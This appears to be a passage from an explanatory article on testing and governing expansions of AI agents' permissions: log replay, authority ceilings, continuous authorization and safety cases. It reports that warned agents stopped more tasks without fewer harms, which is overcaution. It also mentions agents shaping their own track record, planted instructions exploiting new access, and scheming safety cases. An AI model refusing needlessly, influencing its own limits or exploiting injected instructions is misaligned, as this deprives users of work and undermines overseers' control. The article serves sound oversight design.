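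The reruns took about 32,000 agent calls, half as many as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. But recording the log had taken another 103,000 calls. If these are included, the live test would take about half as many calls as the reruns. Rerunning therefore saves calls only for a company that already has both the log, as most companies with a working agent might, and the saved copies, which few are likely to keep. In this experiment the copies filled 441 gigabytes, although the researchers calculated that 173 would have been enough.

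One assumption behind the replay is that nothing else about the system changes. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the agent's model, the new model reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, so they could not determine the outcome of any episode from the old log. A company that introduces a stronger model and a new permission together would have the same problem.

The other assumption is that knowing about the change does not alter how the agent acts. Telling an agent about a stopping gate raised the number of stopped tasks from 153 to 181 out of 400. Harmful episodes stayed at 10, so the warning made the agent less useful without making it safer.

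The accuracy of reruns also depends on how closely a restored sandbox matches the real system. Suppose 40% of episodes need a rerun, and flaws in the restored copies could shift the harm rate in those episodes by five percentage points. The overall estimate could then be wrong by two points (0.40 × 5 = 2). Zhao and colleagues prove that, with a possible error that large, no number of reruns can reliably show that the change is safe if the true rate is only one point below the company's limit. In all four of their comparisons, the live harm rate was higher than predicted, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, so the estimates made the change look slightly safer than it was.

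### Why strict logs say little about looser rules

Suppose a gate already stops tasks above 0.94, and the company wants to raise the threshold to 0.98. The log of the four-call episode now ends at the third call. Under the looser gate, that call would run and the agent would continue, but the log doesn't contain a fourth call because the agent never made one. Recording more episodes under the strict gate would not supply the missing calls, because the gate would stop those episodes in the same way.

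Expanding an agent's authority means loosening a rule, and logs recorded under a strict rule are not enough to determine whether a looser one is safe. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to record logs under the most permissive gate that is safe, then use them to evaluate stricter ones. They did this themselves, so every gate they tested was a new restriction on an agent whose calls had all been allowed to run. Their results are good evidence that reruns can predict the effect of a restriction, but nobody has yet shown that reruns work as well for an expansion.

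The method could still reduce the work of testing a permission change. For example, the coding assistant's team could search its logs for calls that failed because the token covered only one repository. If the agent's input doesn't indicate that it has a broader token, its behaviour should change only from those calls onward. If 50 of 1,000 logged tasks contain such a call, the team could rerun those 50 in a copy of the company's systems and keep the recorded results for the other 950.

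This shortcut would fail if the assistant's instructions listed the new repositories, because the assistant might then use them in any task. It would also fail if an attacker learned about the broader access and planted instructions to exploit it. A new tool is even harder to assess this way. The agent normally reads a description of its tools before its first step, so every episode could go differently from the start.

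The harm in these experiments was also frequent and mild. The agents used small open models in a coding sandbox and a simulated airline booking service, and were not trying to hide anything. A prediction accurate to within a percentage point is useful when the agent breaks a rule in 16% of episodes, but it isn't precise enough for a failure that would destroy a company's data once in 100,000 tasks.

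### Tying authority to evidence

Since predictions may be wrong, a company can also plan to withdraw authority when the reasons for granting it no longer hold. Shajari calls this continuous authorization and published a design for it in November 2026. In this design, the person or organisation responsible for an agent sets a ceiling on its authority, and below that ceiling the agent gets only as much authority as the current evidence supports under the company's policy.

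The system records which evidence depends on which conditions. When it detects a change, it looks up the affected evidence, checks whether that evidence still applies and recalculates the agent's authority. If the authority has changed, the system raises a counter called the authority epoch. Every approval carries the epoch in which the system issued it, and a gateway rejects any approval from an earlier epoch. In Shajari's example, an agent gets approval for a trade in epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, the agent's trading limit falls and epoch 42 begins. The gateway then rejects the order, which the queue might otherwise still execute.

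Shajari tested the design with an open-source trading agent and a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence initially supported live orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the system ended live trading and cut the limit to $1,000, with human approval required. When normal conditions returned, it restored the earlier authority. It also rejected an order approved before the cut, and it correctly ignored a change to a dashboard's colours.

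In these tests, Shajari reduced an agent's authority and then restored it, but did not test an agent that starts with little authority and gains more in steps. The restored agent only returned to a level that the evidence had already supported. An agent gaining authority for the first time would need new evidence at each level, and evidence from one level may not apply to the next. Shajari notes that success with simulated trades is weak evidence of what happens when a real order moves the market price or the broker's system fails.

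The system also cannot react to a change it does not detect, such as the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Shajari designed both the system and the test scenarios, so the results show that the software does what he intended, but not how well it would handle failures he did not think of.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the design does not determine this. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy limited the agent to $1,000 and ended live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The software can apply either policy consistently.

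### Whether good performance should earn more authority

Zhang and Zhang also propose a ceiling and explain why an agent's record should never raise it. When a user grants authority, the system fixes the ceiling and a list of the changes that the grant can survive. If anything else changes, it suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be within the ceiling. The agent's active authority can rise and fall, but the system always limits it to the overlap with the ceiling:

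active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The paper proves that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every action that matters and correctly identifies what each could do. Any other agent it hands work to must also stay within the ceiling. The paper does not measure how the design performs in practice or settle how to choose the ceiling. A ceiling that is too high offers little protection, and one that is too low keeps interrupting useful work.

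The argument for a fixed ceiling is that a good record shows an agent is competent, but not that it can resist an attacker's instructions or handle a new tool safely. The agent may also have helped produce the record, for example by running its own tests. If good results could raise the ceiling, the agent would have some control over its own limits.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a more gradual system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence in that skill and a recorded decision by a person, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. The human decision answers part of Zhang and Zhang's objection, because the agent can't promote itself. But that person may rely on evidence the agent produced, and a long run of successes can make each further promotion look routine. A ceiling set at the start, before the agent has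 a track record that could sway the decision, would limit how far a series of promotions could go.

### Safety cases that expect updates

A safety assessment written as a structured argument is often called a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a pattern for systems that change often. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". A developer supports this claim with four kinds of evidence:

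- It followed its procedure for controlling changes and can undo the update.
- Tests found no statistically significant decline compared with the previous version or another system.
- Safety measurements taken during use remain within limits set in advance.
- Records show that somebody checked and approved the revised safety case.

This makes the argument easier to maintain, because the developer can replace only the evidence that an update affects. Its weak point is the comparison with the previous version, because several small declines could each pass the test. The limits on safety measurements could catch the cumulative decline, but only if the developer sets them from the original baseline and measures the right harm.

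Lee and colleagues have not tested the pattern. Their case study applied a different pattern, for systems with no agreed correct answer, to an AI system that replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. In 200 artificial cases, reviews by a person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The study covered only one version of the system, so it doesn't show how well a safety case holds up over a series of updates.

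### How five small steps can more than double the risk

Suppose a company gives an agent five new permissions, one at a time, and each raises the estimated risk by 20%. The company's rule requires a full reassessment when risk rises by more than 25%. No permission triggers a reassessment if the company measures each increase from the previous step, but the second one does if it measures from the risk before any were granted.

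| After grant | Risk, with the baseline as 1 | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 20% | 149% |

If the company compares each version with the previous one, the increase is always 20%, so the rule never requires a reassessment. After the fifth grant, the risk is about 2.5 times the baseline (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49), even though everyone has followed the rule. If the company compares each version with the baseline, the risk exceeds the limit at the second grant. Comparing only with the previous version has the same weakness that reviewers found in aviation's changed-product process, which handled separate changes well but not their cumulative effects.

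Comparing with the baseline does not keep risk down by itself. Suppose the company reassesses at the second grant, accepts the higher risk and makes that version the new baseline. The rule next applies at the fourth grant, when the risk is again 44% above the baseline. After two full assessments instead of none, the company could still end up with 2.5 times the original risk, though people would at least have examined the total and accepted it. To prevent the increase, the company would also need a limit that doesn't move with the baseline. A limit of twice the original risk, for example, would rule out the fourth grant.

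The risks of real permissions may not multiply this way. When a new permission completes a dangerous combination, such as access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, the risk may rise from almost zero, which makes a percentage increase nearly meaningless. A company would need a separate rule for such combinations.

### Whether anyone can measure a 20% increase

Few companies could estimate these percentages accurately. Suppose an agent does harm in 1% of tasks, and a new permission raises this to 1.2%. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a company would need about 43,000 test runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 1,000 runs of each, it would expect 10 harmful results before the change and 12 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

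The total change since the baseline is larger and much easier to detect. After five grants, the harm rate in this example would be about 2.5%, and about 1,200 runs of each version would be enough to detect the increase. A company that tests only the latest step is therefore testing for the difference that is hardest to detect. If it treats "no significant decline" as proof of safety, as a developer could when using Lee and colleagues' pattern, it may approve all five steps because its tests are too small to detect the increase at each one.

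AgentRiskBOM gives each agent a risk score out of 100, based on factors such as its autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data and weak oversight. When Dutta and Moharir scored the same agents with a second formula, the two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave an agent the same risk label only 46% of the time. They recommend using the score to decide which agents to examine first. A rise in the score from 50 to 60 is no reason to think that harm has become 20% more likely.

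Rare disasters are the hardest to estimate because a company may never see one in testing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two disasters, each caused by a single routine change to ordinary software. In 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Counting earlier failures would have done little to predict either loss, but engineers could have asked how far a faulty update would spread before anyone could stop it. They can ask the same about an agent's new permission, even if they don't know how likely a failure is.

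### What frequent reassessment costs

In a separate benchmark, Shajari's software recalculated an agent's authority in about four millionths of a second. This excludes collecting new evidence, which takes most of the time. Lee and colleagues also warn that a safety case continuously updated with operating data could overwhelm the people who maintain it, and that tools to automate the work do not yet exist at the scale the largest AI systems would need.

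The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of how much human effort a review can take. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining one published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. That is about four person-months of work. A team that changes an agent's permissions every week could not repeat such a review each time. In the invented example, five reviews of this size would take 20 person-months, while reviewing only the second and fourth grants would take eight.

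Too much assessment can also keep useful agents from being deployed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe in advance. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits an ordinary assessment, which makes it safer but limits it to narrow, procedural work. The report suggests that an agent might instead submit each plan for approval. That would avoid reassessing the whole agent, but it would bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

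A clearer safety case would make many reviews shorter. The external reviewers recommend that developers define the system they have assessed, justify how long the assessment should remain valid, and explain what behaviour would invalidate it. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind's safety case covered only the model or also its tools and long-term memory, so an engineer adding a new tool could not have learned from it whether the safety argument still applied.
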